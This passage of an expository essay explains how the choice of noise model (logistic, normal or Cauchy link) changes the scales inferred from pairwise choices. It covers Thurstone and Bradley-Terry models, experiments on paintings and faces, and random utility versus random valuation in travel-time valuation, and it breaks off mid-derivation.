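# How the choice of noise model affects scales inferred from pairwise preferences

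## How a scale is read off pairwise choices

Paired comparison measures how much of some quality each of several options has when no instrument can measure the quality directly. People judge the options two at a time, a researcher counts how often each option wins, and a statistical model turns the counts into one number per option. Psychologists developed the method for judgments of weight, shades of grey and handwriting. Economists use it to put a money value on travel time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists wine tasting, chess, educational assessment and the development of large language models among the uses of the Bradley-Terry model, the best-known model of this kind.

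The statistical models rely on some inconsistency in people's choices. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, started from the observation that a person who faces the same options again does not always make the same choice, even when the circumstances seem the same in every relevant respect. A model of such choices needs a noise model, which is an assumption about where the randomness enters and what distribution it follows. Researchers observe the choices but have to assume the noise model, and different assumptions can produce different scales from the same choices.

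### One pair of options

Suppose a person chooses between A and B 100 times and takes A 75 times. This person tends to prefer A, but to estimate by how much, the researcher needs a link function F, which turns the gap between two scale values into a probability of choosing one option over the other.

One common link is the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Solving F(x) = 0.75 gives a gap of x = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Another is the cumulative normal distribution. Three quarters of a standard normal distribution lies below about 0.67, so this link gives a gap of about 0.67. The size of the gap therefore depends on the researcher's choice of link as well as on the data.

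The difference between 1.10 and 0.67 is partly a difference of unit, like that between centimetres and inches. If it were only that, every gap would convert at the same rate. But if the person chooses C over D 99 times in 100, the logistic gap is 4.60 and the normal gap is 2.33. Under both links, the gap between C and D is larger than the gap between A and B, but it is 4.2 times as large under the logistic link and 3.4 times as large under the normal link.

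Both are instances of a general form. Write u(a) for the scale value of option a. Then

P(a over b) = F(u(a) − u(b)),

where F rises as the gap grows and F(x) + F(−x) = 1, so that it makes no difference which option comes first. Models of this form are Fechnerian, after Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. The form has consequences before anyone chooses F. If a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c at least as often as the more lopsided of those two results, because the gap from a to c is the sum of the other two gaps. Choices can break this rule, and where they do so systematically no choice of link will make a Fechnerian model fit.

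### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The type of scale the numbers form determines what a researcher may conclude from them. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, S. S. Stevens (1946) sorted scales into types by the changes one can make to the numbers without defeating their purpose, and three of those types matter here.

| Scale | Changes that leave it intact | A statement it supports | Example |
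|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | A is better than B | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | The gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | A has twice as much as B | Length |

Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but only 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit, so whether it is "twice as hot" depends on the scale. On both scales, however, the gap between the second and third temperatures is twice the gap between the first and second. Ordinal information covers only which option is better, while cardinal information also covers how large one gap is relative to another. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, is enough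 to represent cardinal information.

Statisticians have long argued over the typology. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it as a guide for designing statistical software. Stevens himself acknowledged that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results. The argument about scales from choices uses only one point from the typology, that a claim is about the convention if it changes when somebody picks another zero or unit.

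### Zero and unit

In a Fechnerian model, both the zero and the unit are conventions. The formula uses only the differences between scale values, so adding the same constant to every value doesn't change any predicted choice probability. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes the two usual ways of fixing the zero, which are to make the values sum to zero or to set one reference option to zero. Her example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities as places to spend a semester. With a normal link and Stockholm as the reference, London has a value of 0.98, Paris 0.56 and Milan 0.24. The model then predicts that a student would choose London over Paris with probability F(0.98 − 0.56), about 0.66.

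London's value is 1.75 times that of Paris on this scale, where Stockholm is set to zero, but it would be 2.3 times that of Paris if Cattelan had set Milan to zero instead. The gap between London and Paris is three quarters of the gap between Paris and Stockholm whichever university is set to zero. Stockholm's zero also doesn't mean that the students saw no value in going there. As Cattelan notes, two people can give identical answers to every comparison even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

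The unit is arbitrary for a different reason. The data determine only the size of a gap relative to the noise. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write the probability of choice as F(gap/σ), where σ measures the amount of noise. Under the logistic link, a gap of 1.10 with σ = 1 and a gap of 2.20 with σ = 2 both give 75 choices in 100. If one person chooses A 75 times in 100 and another chooses it 95 times, the second may care more about the difference or may judge more consistently. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, reports that economists face this problem whenever they merge data sets, because survey answers tend to be less noisy than choices in actual markets. A ratio of two effects within one data set, such as the value of a saved minute relative to the value of a pound, avoids this problem because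 the unit cancels.

### How noise on each option produces the link

In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described a mechanism that yields the normal link. Each time an observer looks at a specimen of handwriting, the specimen makes a momentary impression of excellence, and the impression fluctuates from one look to the next. The observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The specimen's scale value S is its most common impression, and its dispersion σ is the standard deviation of the fluctuations. With normal fluctuations,

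S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the observed proportion (0.67 for 75 per cent), and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgment. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions.

A single proportion is not enough to solve for all these unknowns. Thurstone calculated that, even if r is the same for every pair, a researcher needs at least five specimens to solve for the rest. His simplest version, Case V, makes the fluctuations independent and all the dispersions equal, which reduces the formula to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂. The 75 per cent then corresponds to a gap of 0.95 if the unit is the dispersion of one specimen, and 0.67 if the unit is the standard deviation of the difference. If impressions of B instead fluctuate twice as widely as impressions of A, the same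 75 per cent implies a gap of 1.51 in units of A's dispersion. If the dispersions are equal but the observer's generous and severe moods affect both specimens together, so that r is 0.5, the gap falls from 0.95 to 0.67. Thurstone warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test.

When the judgments come from one observer, he treated the normal curve as part of the scale's definition, not as an assumption. He considered the psychological scale an artificial construct, which the researcher spaces so that the fluctuations come out normal. Distance on such a scale reflects how often people confuse two options. He thought the definition could fail if the spacing that makes one specimen's fluctuations normal did not do the same for its neighbours. He wrote that a rectangular distribution leads to predicted proportions that differ grossly from the observed ones, and he suggested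 trying triangular and other forms as alternatives to the normal.

The same reasoning works for other distributions. Let the momentary value of each option be u plus a random term ε. The person picks a when u(a) + ε(a) exceeds u(b) + ε(b), that is, when ε(b) − ε(a) is smaller than the gap u(a) − u(b). The link function F gives the probability of this for each size of gap. Normal noise on each option gives a normal link, while noise from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution that describes the largest of many random quantities, gives the logistic link.

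Thompson and Singh gave a reason for each link in 1967, as Hamilton and his co-authors recount. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches the normal. If it is the largest of them, its distribution approaches the Gumbel or one of two relatives, and the choices follow the logistic link on a suitable scale. Nobody observes the small stimuli, so the argument makes both links plausible but doesn't show which is right.

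The model with the logistic link is the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 as a way to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength π and sets

P(a over b) = π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)).

Setting u = ln π turns this into the Fechnerian form with a logistic F. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. The strengths of A and B are in the ratio 3 to 1, so their difference in u is again ln 3, or about 1.10. The ratio gives the odds of choosing A over B, not how many times better A is, because a noisier judge with the same opinion of both options would produce a smaller ratio.

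### Why consistent choices give only an order

Now suppose the person chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C every time. Giving A, B and C the values 3, 2, 1 reproduces these choices perfectly, but so does 9, 4, 1 or 1000, 2, 1. Batley argues more generally that when choice involves no randomness, any transformation of the values that keeps their order works equally well, and the theory gives no basis for comparing differences in utility, the economists' term for scale value.

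Fitting a Fechnerian model to such data does not help. Cattelan observes that a player who wins every match receives an infinite estimate under both the Bradley-Terry and the Thurstone model. Hamilton and colleagues give a condition for finite estimates: however the options are split into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten a member of the other. Researchers can get finite estimates by penalizing extreme values, but the penalty then determines how far ahead the unbeaten option is placed. In the first example, the information about the size of the preference comes from the 25 times the person chose B.

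Inconsistent choices alone are not enough to determine the gaps between utilities. Batley gives an example in which a person chooses among three options, X, Y and Z, five times. X has a utility of 1 on three occasions and 4 on the other two, while Y stays at 2 and Z at 3. The person therefore picks Z three times, X twice and Y never. Squaring every utility changes all the gaps but none of the choices. The randomness here comes from changes in the person's preference order, and the choice frequencies measure only how often each order occurs.

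Researchers can infer the sizes of the differences between options if they assume that each option has a fixed value, that noise is added to it, and that the noise has the same distribution whatever the value. Under these assumptions, only changing the scale's zero or unit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Results about the power of paired comparisons depend on these assumptions. Shah and colleagues prove that the error in quality scores recovered from pairwise choices shrinks at the same rate as with direct numerical ratings, up to constant factors. Their proof assumes that both F and σ are known.

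### Shape, attachment and source

A noise model specifies three things. One is the shape of the noise distribution, which may be normal, logistic, or heavier-tailed. In a Fechnerian model, the shape determines F, the function that converts differences on the scale into choice probabilities. It therefore determines how much further apart two options must be if one is chosen over the other 99 times in 100 rather than 75.

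Attachment refers to which quantity the noise is added to. A researcher can add noise of constant variance to the utility of each option (random utility) or to the difference between a person's valuation of a good and its price (random valuation). Following Block and Marschak, economists also use "random utility" much more broadly, for any model in which a person maximises a utility that varies from one occasion to the next. Batley's example with X, Y and Z is random utility in that broad sense. From here on, the term has the narrow meaning.

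The Bradley-Terry model shows how much an inferred scale can depend on where the noise is attached. If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. One way to derive these probabilities is to add Gumbel noise of constant variance to the logarithms of the strengths. On that logarithmic scale, the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C are both 1.10. Hamilton and colleagues also derive the model from impressions that follow exponential distributions, with the strengths as their means. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the noise grows with the strength. This gives the same choice probabilities for every pair, but on the scale of the means the gap between A and B is 6 and the gap between B and C is 2. The choices therefore can't determine whether the two gaps are equal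 or one is three times the other, and treating them as equal requires assuming that the noise has the same spread everywhere on the scale.

If A is chosen 75 times in 100, the noise may come from one person who wavers, or from differences among 100 people who choose once each, 75 of whom firmly prefer A. Thurstone distinguished these cases. For a group of judges, he treated the normal curve as an assumption, which he considered safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. In his companion paper *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he added that the proportions in his law are proportions of similar judgments, since there is no objective standard for calling any of them correct.

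Economists later applied the model to populations instead of single people. Batley quotes Daniel McFadden as saying that one person drawing a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to an experimenter drawing people with fixed but differing utility functions. The same formula therefore fits both kinds of data. Researchers cannot tell which kind they have from a survey with one choice per respondent, but they can if they ask each respondent the same question several times. If the 100 people are all certain of their answers, the gap of 1.10 reflects the size of a majority, and asking them to judge more carefully would not change it.

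## The same choices scaled with normal, logistic and heavy-tailed noise

Suppose people choose option A over a baseline 99% of the time and option B over the same baseline 60% of the time. Every Fechnerian model ranks A above B, but the distance between them on the scale depends on the link function.

The logistic link puts A 4.60 above the baseline and B 0.41 above it, so A's gap is 11.3 times B's. The normal link gives gaps of 2.33 and 0.25, a ratio of 9.2. A third candidate is the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has tails so heavy that it has no finite variance. Its link, F(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, gives gaps of 31.8 and 0.32, a ratio of about 98.

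The difference comes from the 1% of choices in which the baseline wins. Large fluctuations are rare under normal noise, so a lead of 2.33 standard deviations is enough to keep the baseline's wins to 1%. Cauchy noise produces very large fluctuations much more often, so A needs a much larger lead to lose only once in 100 comparisons. The table gives the gap for several win rates against the baseline, with B's gap as the unit.

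| Win rate against the baseline | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 6.5 | 7.3 | 19.4 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 11.3 | 98 |
| 99.9% | 12.2 | 17.0 | 980 |

The normal and logistic links give almost the same scale up to a win rate of about 90% when expressed in the same unit. They differ by 23% at a win rate of 99% and by 40% at 99.9%. The Cauchy link already differs noticeably from both at 90%.

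Comparing A directly with B would do little to show which model is right. The predicted probability that A beats B is 98.1% with a normal link, 98.5% with a logistic link and 99.0% with a Cauchy link. These predictions differ by less than one percentage point, even though the models' estimates of the relative size of the gaps differ by a factor of ten. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the baseline beats A twice in 100 comparisons instead of once, the ratio of the gaps falls from 9.2 to 8.1 under the normal link, from 11.3 to 9.6 under the logistic link and from 98 to 49 under the Cauchy link.

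### Testing a link with chains of comparisons

Some sets of comparisons distinguish better between noise models, because the gaps in a Fechnerian model have to add up. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The gap from A to C is then twice the gap from A to B, so A should beat C 98.8% of the time under the logistic model, 99.5% under the normal and 94.9% under the Cauchy.

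A researcher could tell the Cauchy link from the logistic with between 100 and 200 comparisons of A with C. Telling the logistic from the normal takes far more, because in 1,000 comparisons C would beat A about 12 times under the logistic link and about 5 times under the normal. A test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs roughly 1,100 to 1,500 comparisons, depending on which link is the null hypothesis. This assumes that the researcher knows the two 90% rates exactly. Having to estimate them from data would raise the number.

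The two links are harder to tell apart when the steps are smaller. If A beats B and B beats C, each 75% of the time, the logistic link implies that A beats C 90.0% of the time and the normal link implies 91.1%. Distinguishing these takes more than 5,000 comparisons. Very large steps are also a poor test, because C rarely beats A under either link. With two steps of 99%, C would win about once in 10,000 comparisons under the logistic link and almost never under the normal. If people then press the wrong key once in 100 comparisons, C gains about 10 wins in every 1,000, which is more than the difference between the two models.

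### Measuring gaps without choosing a link

With enough suitable options, a researcher can measure the ratio of A's gap to B's without assuming a particular link. Starting with B, which beats the baseline 60% of the time, the researcher finds a series of options that each beat the previous one 60% of the time. In a Fechnerian model, equal choice probabilities mean equal gaps, so each step in the series is as large as B's gap, whatever F is. The researcher then compares A with the options in the series. If people choose A over the ninth option more than half the time, but over the tenth less than half the time, A's gap is between nine and ten times B's, which is consistent with the normal link but not with the other two.

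The general result rests on the same additivity. Suppose a scale u with link F and a scale v with link G both reproduce every choice probability. Since both links are increasing, there must be an increasing function m that converts each gap on the first scale into the matching gap on the second. If a beats b by a gap of s on the first scale, and b beats c by a gap of t, then a beats c by s + t. The gaps on the second scale have to add up too, so

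m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds for all s and t in some range around zero, the only increasing solutions are m(s) = ks with k positive. The two scales can then differ only in their unit and their zero, so the choices determine an interval scale even though the link is unspecified.

Gérard Debreu proved a theorem of this kind in 1958. He required that, for any four options, if people choose a over b at least as often as c over d, they also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. He also required that for any choice probability between two that occur, some option produces it. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves a version for preferences between responses to the same prompt, as a step towards training language models without assuming a link. This version requires that, for every gap the scale can produce and every sufficiently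 small further gap, some prompt has three responses separated by exactly those two gaps, and that all three pairs can occur in the data. Under these conditions the scale is fixed up to one common unit and a separate zero for each prompt.

No finite table of comparisons satisfies such a condition, and small tables are far from satisfying it. Suppose, in the earlier example, that A beats B 98.5% of the time. Because this is more than the 60% of the time that B beats the baseline, the gap from B to A must exceed the gap from the baseline to B, so A is more than twice as far from the baseline as B is. Nothing more follows without an assumption about the link, because for any ratio above 2, whether 2.1 or 1,000, some increasing, symmetric F reproduces all three results exactly. Each further option adds inequalities that narrow the range, and the ladder works because its rungs are placed where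 they narrow it most. A researcher can add rungs at will when the options are weights, sounds or sums of money, but can't produce paintings or football teams of whatever quality a rung requires.

Another way to recover the scale is to use a variable that shifts the gap between two items by a known amount. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) estimates item scores this way, leaving the noise distribution unspecified and using the variable to fix the unit. In its analysis of 1,230 basketball games, the variable is the difference between the two teams' winning percentages. The variable has to vary continuously over a wide enough range. In the paper's example of what can go wrong, the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 and the variable is always either above 2 or below −2. For gaps of 1 or less, the variable then decides every comparison,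 so no amount of data can distinguish these gaps from one another. If the variable also takes values around zero, the noise and the gap sometimes decide the result, so the size of the gap can be measured.

### Whether the choice of link matters in practice

Many statisticians regard the choice between the standard models as unimportant. The best-known argument comes from Hal Stern, who in 1990 connected the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models through a single family. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) describes his construction as a comparison of two gamma random variables, whose shape parameter r selects the model. It is like a game in which two players score points at random at different rates, and the first to reach r points wins. With r = 1 this gives the Bradley-Terry model, and as r grows it approaches the Thurstone model. In the chain with two steps of 90%, the model with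 r = 3 predicts that A beats C 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.8% for Bradley-Terry and 99.5% for Thurstone.

Stern (1992) fitted members of this family to several sets of sports results, found the fits almost identical, and concluded that such models are empirically equivalent for practical purposes. Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, also write that there is very little practical difference between logistic and normal models of choice. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) lists "nearly identical estimates" among its reasons for using Bradley-Terry instead of Thurstone's Case V.

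The chain calculations explain Stern's finding. Sports leagues seldom have a thousand matches between the same two unequal teams, so their results can hardly distinguish links that differ mainly in how often they predict upsets. But two models can fit the same results equally well and still give different gaps, as the example of A and B shows. Stern's family of models also runs only from the logistic to the normal, so his finding may not hold for heavier tails.

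Ali and Aslam (2020), in *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis*, fitted a wider range of links to one data set by using the t distribution, whose parameter ν controls the weight of its tails. It is the Cauchy distribution at ν = 1 and nearly normal at ν = 30. Their data are 3,727 citations among four statistics journals between 1987 and 1989, each counted as a win for the cited journal over the citing one. Every value of ν gives the same order: the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* (Series B), *Biometrika*, the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* (JASA) and *Communications in Statistics*.

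| Gap, in multiples of the gap between the top two journals | Cauchy (ν = 1) | Nearly normal (ν = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Second to third | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Third to fourth | 20.5 | 8.7 |

The relative spacing of the top three journals hardly changes with the noise model. *Communications in Statistics* wins less than 8% of its comparisons with each of them. Relative to the gap at the top, its distance below JASA is more than twice as large under Cauchy noise as under nearly normal noise.

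The citation data do not show which distance is right. Ali and Aslam's goodness-of-fit test gives p-values of 0.06 for the Cauchy model, 0.29 for ν = 3 and 0.08 for ν = 30, so it rejects none of them at the usual 5% level. These figures come from estimates with a flat prior, which treats all scores as equally likely at the start. With another common prior, the p-value for ν = 30 falls to 0.03. Which model fits better also varies by pair. The top journal beats *Communications in Statistics* in 94.2% of their 293 citations, compared with 94.4% under the Cauchy model and 96.6% under the nearly normal model (ν = 30). *Biometrika* beats *Communications in Statistics* in 95.7% of 763 citations, compared with 94.1% under the Cauchy model and 95.2% under the nearly normal one. The test also treats each citation as an independent choice, although one article may cite the same journal many times, so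 the data probably distinguish the models even less well than these p-values suggest.

Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, call the equivalence of the models "folklore" and object that it concerns the accuracy of predictions. They instead studied how accurately one can estimate the items' scores when people choose the best of k items rather than the better of two. For a broad class of noise distributions, including the one behind the Bradley-Terry model, larger sets barely reduce the error. For some other distributions, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/k², as if each choice from a large set contained all the information in its pairwise comparisons. The noise model therefore matters when designing such an experiment. However, this contrast appears only as the sets grow beyond pairs, and Vojnović and Yun assume that the researcher knows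 the noise distribution, so their result does not contradict Stern's finding about pairs.

*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* discusses studies that used normal scores to scale the food preferences of great apes and golden lion tamarins. The tamarins liked raisins and mealworms almost equally, and egg much less. The article warns that the normal distribution may not describe such choices and recommends the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes logistic noise, for rare events and skewed choices. The two models do diverge for rare events, but that alone is no reason to prefer the logistic, because it also makes an assumption about the tails. Only many lopsided comparisons could show which model is better.

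### Item scores and covariate effects under a wrong link

When a model includes covariates, such as playing at home or the price of an option, the wrong noise model may bias some estimates and leave others accurate. Song and colleagues simulated a tournament in which each pair of about 100 items met once, and repeated it 1,000 times. They drew noise with a standard deviation of 1 from a normal distribution, a logistic distribution and a skewed mixture with two peaks. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with covariates to each set of results, which assumes logistic noise with a standard deviation of 1.81. An item whose true score was 0.46 was overestimated by 0.17 with normal noise, 0.21 with logistic noise and 0.22 with the mixture. When the noise matched the model, the error was about 0.01. The estimated effects of the two covariates were nearly correct in every case.

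Most of the error in the item scores is a scaling error. The logistic noise has the right shape but the wrong amount, and the resulting error is about as large as in the other two cases. A second item, with half the first one's true score, was overestimated by roughly the same percentage, so the ratio between the two estimated scores stays between 1.96 and 2.04 in all three cases, close to the true ratio of 2. A Bradley-Terry model would usually compensate for a wrong noise level by rescaling every estimate. Song and colleagues prevented this by fixing the coefficient of a third covariate at 1, which held both the noise level and the unit constant and shifted the discrepancy into the item scores. All the true gaps in the simulation were also less than one standard deviation of the noise, the range in which link functions of different shapes agree.

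The accuracy of the covariate effects also has a simple explanation in the simulation's design, although Song and colleagues suggest that it may come from the large number of comparisons behind each effect. Each of the two covariates affects the result directly and again through the third covariate, with the same strength and the opposite sign, so neither has a net influence on who wins. A fitted model will find no net influence whatever link it uses, and because the third coefficient is fixed at 1, the other two must then take their true values. The simulation therefore can't show that covariate effects are accurate in general when the link is wrong.

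Two older theorems give conditions under which they do survive, at least as ratios. Paul Ruud proved one in 1983 for maximum-likelihood estimates of choice models, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan proved a more general one in 1989. Suppose that each option has several attributes, that the choice depends on a weighted sum of the differences in attributes plus noise, and that a researcher fits a model with the wrong link. Under those conditions, the estimated weights may be too large or too small, but all by the same factor, so their ratios are correct in large samples.

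The result depends on three main conditions:

- The noise is independent of the attributes. This excludes noise whose variance changes from one question to the next, as it may in surveys on the value of travel time.
- Among all comparisons with the same true weighted sum, the average of each attribute difference is a linear function of that sum. Attributes with a joint normal distribution satisfy this, as do other distributions whose contours are ellipses.
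- The fitting criterion is convex, with a single best fit. Logistic and normal models satisfy this when fitted by maximum likelihood, but a Cauchy model does not. The true noise may still be Cauchy.

The proof compares any candidate set of weights with the correct one. Comparisons with the same true weighted sum and the same noise have the same outcome, but the candidate weights assign them different predicted gaps. Replacing these predictions with their average cannot make the expected fit worse, because the criterion is convex. The second condition makes that average a linear function of the true weighted sum. So for every candidate, some multiple of the true weights fits at least as well, and the best fit must have this form.

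Experiments usually break the second condition. For example, A could be the baseline with one extra feature and B the baseline with a different one. Each feature is either present or absent, so its distribution is far from normal. The features' weights are the gaps of A and B, so the ratio of the weights is 9.2, 11.3 or 98, depending on the link. The scores in an ordinary Bradley-Terry table have the same problem, since each item is in effect an attribute that is either present or absent.

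When attributes can vary continuously, a researcher can avoid the problem by looking for points of indifference. If people choose a trip that is 10 minutes faster as often as one that is £2 cheaper, the gap between the two is zero under every link, because F(0) is always one half. Ten minutes are then worth £2 in a Fechnerian model. The link matters when the researcher has to infer the point of indifference from questions some distance from it.

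### Liking for paintings and faces

Researchers often use preference scales to claim that people like one thing, for example, twice as much as another. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* (Kattner and Gast, 2022) tested whether the Bradley-Terry model can support such claims. In the first experiment, people recruited online compared 20 abstract paintings by four little-known artists. Each person saw all 190 possible pairs once and clicked on the painting they liked better. The participants also rated each painting from −10 to 10 before and after the comparisons.

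The Bradley-Terry model fitted the pooled choices of 144 people well. Kattner and Gast tested it against a model that gives each pair its own unrestricted probability. The test statistic was 164.4 (p = 0.63), close to the value of about 171 expected if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The most popular painting had a strength 16.58 times that of the least popular, which Kattner and Gast interpret to mean that it was liked more than 16 times as strongly.

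A ratio of strengths gives only the odds of a choice, so the good fit does not establish that figure as a ratio of liking. The odds of choosing the first painting over the second are about 16.6 to 1, a probability of 94%, and 137 of the 144 people (95%) chose the first. Each person compared the two paintings only once, and most participants were individually fairly consistent. They produced on average 39 circular triads (cases where a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a), compared with 285 expected from random clicking. Much of the randomness that sets the unit of this scale may therefore be disagreement between people.

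The ratings were a nearly linear function of the logarithm of strength, which accounts for 89% of the variation in the first ratings and 97% in the second. Kattner and Gast conclude that ratings cannot be read directly as amounts of liking and that an exponential transformation would turn them into a ratio scale of liking. One could equally conclude that the logarithmic scale is the better measure of liking, since it fits the choices just as well and people's ratings already agree with it.

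The fit is also not strong evidence for a logistic link in particular. Kattner and Gast did not fit other links, and few of the pairs were lopsided enough to tell them apart. For example, the favourite painting in their table beat another by the same artist 119 times out of 144, and that one beat the least popular painting 121 times. From these results, a logistic link predicts about 138 wins for the favourite over the least popular painting, a normal link 140 and a Cauchy link 131. The actual number, 137, is closest to the logistic prediction, but with 144 choices it is also compatible with the normal one.

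The second experiment used photographs of ten young women and ten young men, and the analysis included 196 people. The Bradley-Terry model did not fit the choices well (test statistic 225.3, p = 0.003). Kattner and Gast attribute this to the faces having more than one relevant aspect. They then fitted an elimination-by-aspects model, in which a person may choose an option because it has a feature the other lacks, and added the gender of the face as a feature. The test did not reject this model, though only by a modest margin (p = 0.08). The model gave the most popular face a strength 25.6 times that of the least popular.

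The Bradley-Terry model fitted well when it was applied separately to the female and male participants, whose rankings of the faces differed slightly (test statistics of about 161 in each group, p = 0.70). Another possible explanation for the poor fit to the pooled data is therefore that the two groups had different scales, since a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. Smaller groups make the test less sensitive, but if the faces alone had caused the excess misfit, some of it should have remained within each group, and none is visible.

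Kattner and Gast did not try another link on the pooled choices of faces, so whether one would have fitted is unknown. Even if one had, the gaps between faces on its scale would not have described how much either group liked them. A link can fit pooled choices despite some disagreement between people, but the resulting scale then mixes how strongly they prefer one face to another with how many of them prefer it.

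## The value of travel time in the United Kingdom and Denmark

Governments put a money value on travel time to decide whether a new road or railway is worth its cost, because saved time often makes up a large part of the benefit. In *The value of travel time*, Ojeda Cabral, Batley and Hess (2016) fitted two noise models to the same survey answers from the United Kingdom and Denmark. In most of their comparisons, one model gave a value between 1.3 and 1.85 times as high as the other. The noise model made this large a difference even though the value is a ratio between the effect of a minute and the effect of a penny on people's choices, so the unit of utility cancels.

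Both models use a logistic link. Random utility (RU) applies the noise to the utility of each trip, and random valuation (RV) applies it to the difference between what a saved minute is worth to the traveller and what it costs.

### Surveys that name a price

Researchers have used random utility to value travel time since the 1970s, as Ojeda Cabral and colleagues note. Random valuation came later, from environmental economics, where researchers need to value things that have no market price, such as a wetland or a day's fishing. One method is contingent valuation, a survey that asks people what they would pay. At first, researchers asked directly for the highest amount. In 1979 Bishop and Heberlein introduced a simpler question, which asks each person whether they would pay a single given price. A yes means only that the good is worth at least that price to the person, so researchers need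 a statistical model to estimate its value from the answers.

Hanemann (1984), in *Welfare Evaluations in Contingent Valuation Experiments with Discrete Responses*, built such a model on utility. In its linear version, obtaining the good raises utility by α and paying the price A lowers it by βA, so that

P(yes) = F(α − βA).

Cameron and James (1987), in *Efficient estimation methods for closed-ended contingent valuation surveys*, estimated the valuation directly and illustrated the method with a survey of recreational fishermen. If m is the average valuation and θ measures the spread of the noise in money, then

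P(yes) = F((m − A)/θ).

A year later, Cameron (1988), in *A new paradigm for valuing non-market goods using referendum data*, called the random-utility interpretation of these surveys "too restrictive" and proposed bypassing the utility function. She argued that the answers carry more information than ordinary choices because each one places the person's valuation above or below a price the researcher knows.

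In the linear case, the two formulas are equivalent, so no set of answers could tell them apart. Hanemann and Kanninen (1996), in *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data*, show that setting α = m/θ and β = 1/θ turns one into the other. If a nature reserve is worth £30 to people on average and θ is £10, the valuation model predicts that 73% will agree to pay £20, because F(1) = 0.73. The utility model then has α = 3 and β = 0.1, and it predicts the same 73% because 3 − 2 = 1.

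Hanemann and Kanninen conclude that there is no essential difference between the two approaches, because any utility function with a noise term implies a distribution of valuations, and any distribution of valuations implies a utility function. But in practice researchers usually also assume that the noise is equally large in every question. The two approaches can then differ, because noise that is constant in utility need not be constant in money.

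Park and Loomis (1992), in *Comparing Models for Contingent Valuation Surveys*, looked for such a difference among 490 Californian deer hunters, who were asked whether they would still have made their latest trip if it had cost a stated amount more. The economist K. E. McConnell had identified three conditions under which the two models are equivalent. An extra dollar must add the same amount to utility at every income, with or without access to the hunting site, and for every person.

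The data violated the second and third conditions. In the utility model, each additional dollar of cost lowered utility by 0.010 for most hunters but by only 0.007 for members of hunting organisations. The same noise in utility therefore corresponds to about 1.4 times as much noise in dollars for members. Even so, the average value of a trip was $183 under the utility model and $190 under the valuation model, and the confidence intervals almost coincided. The choice of noise model hardly mattered in this survey, where each hunter valued one trip and only the price varied between questions. Travel-time surveys also vary how much time the traveller can buy.

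### Noise per trip and noise per minute

Let trip 1 take t₁ minutes and cost c₁, and let trip 2 be faster but dearer, with time t₂ and cost c₂. Write v for the value of a minute and λ for the size of the marginal utility of cost, which is the utility a traveller loses by paying one more pound. The utility of each trip is then −λ(v·t + c), and the gap between them is

V₁ − V₂ = λ[(c₂ − c₁) − v(t₁ − t₂)].

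The boundary value b is the price of time implied by the choice, or (c₂ − c₁)/(t₁ − t₂). Substituting it into the formula gives

V₁ − V₂ = λ(t₁ − t₂)(b − v).

Both λ and the time saved are positive, so the sign of the gap depends only on whether the price of a minute is above or below its value. Without noise, a traveller who compared utilities would therefore choose the same trip as one who compared that price with that value, so the better trip is always the same in both models.

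They disagree on how much better it is relative to the noise. Measuring utility in units of the noise gives

RU: P(fast) = F(λ(t₁ − t₂)(v − b))

RV: P(fast) = F(μ(v − b)),

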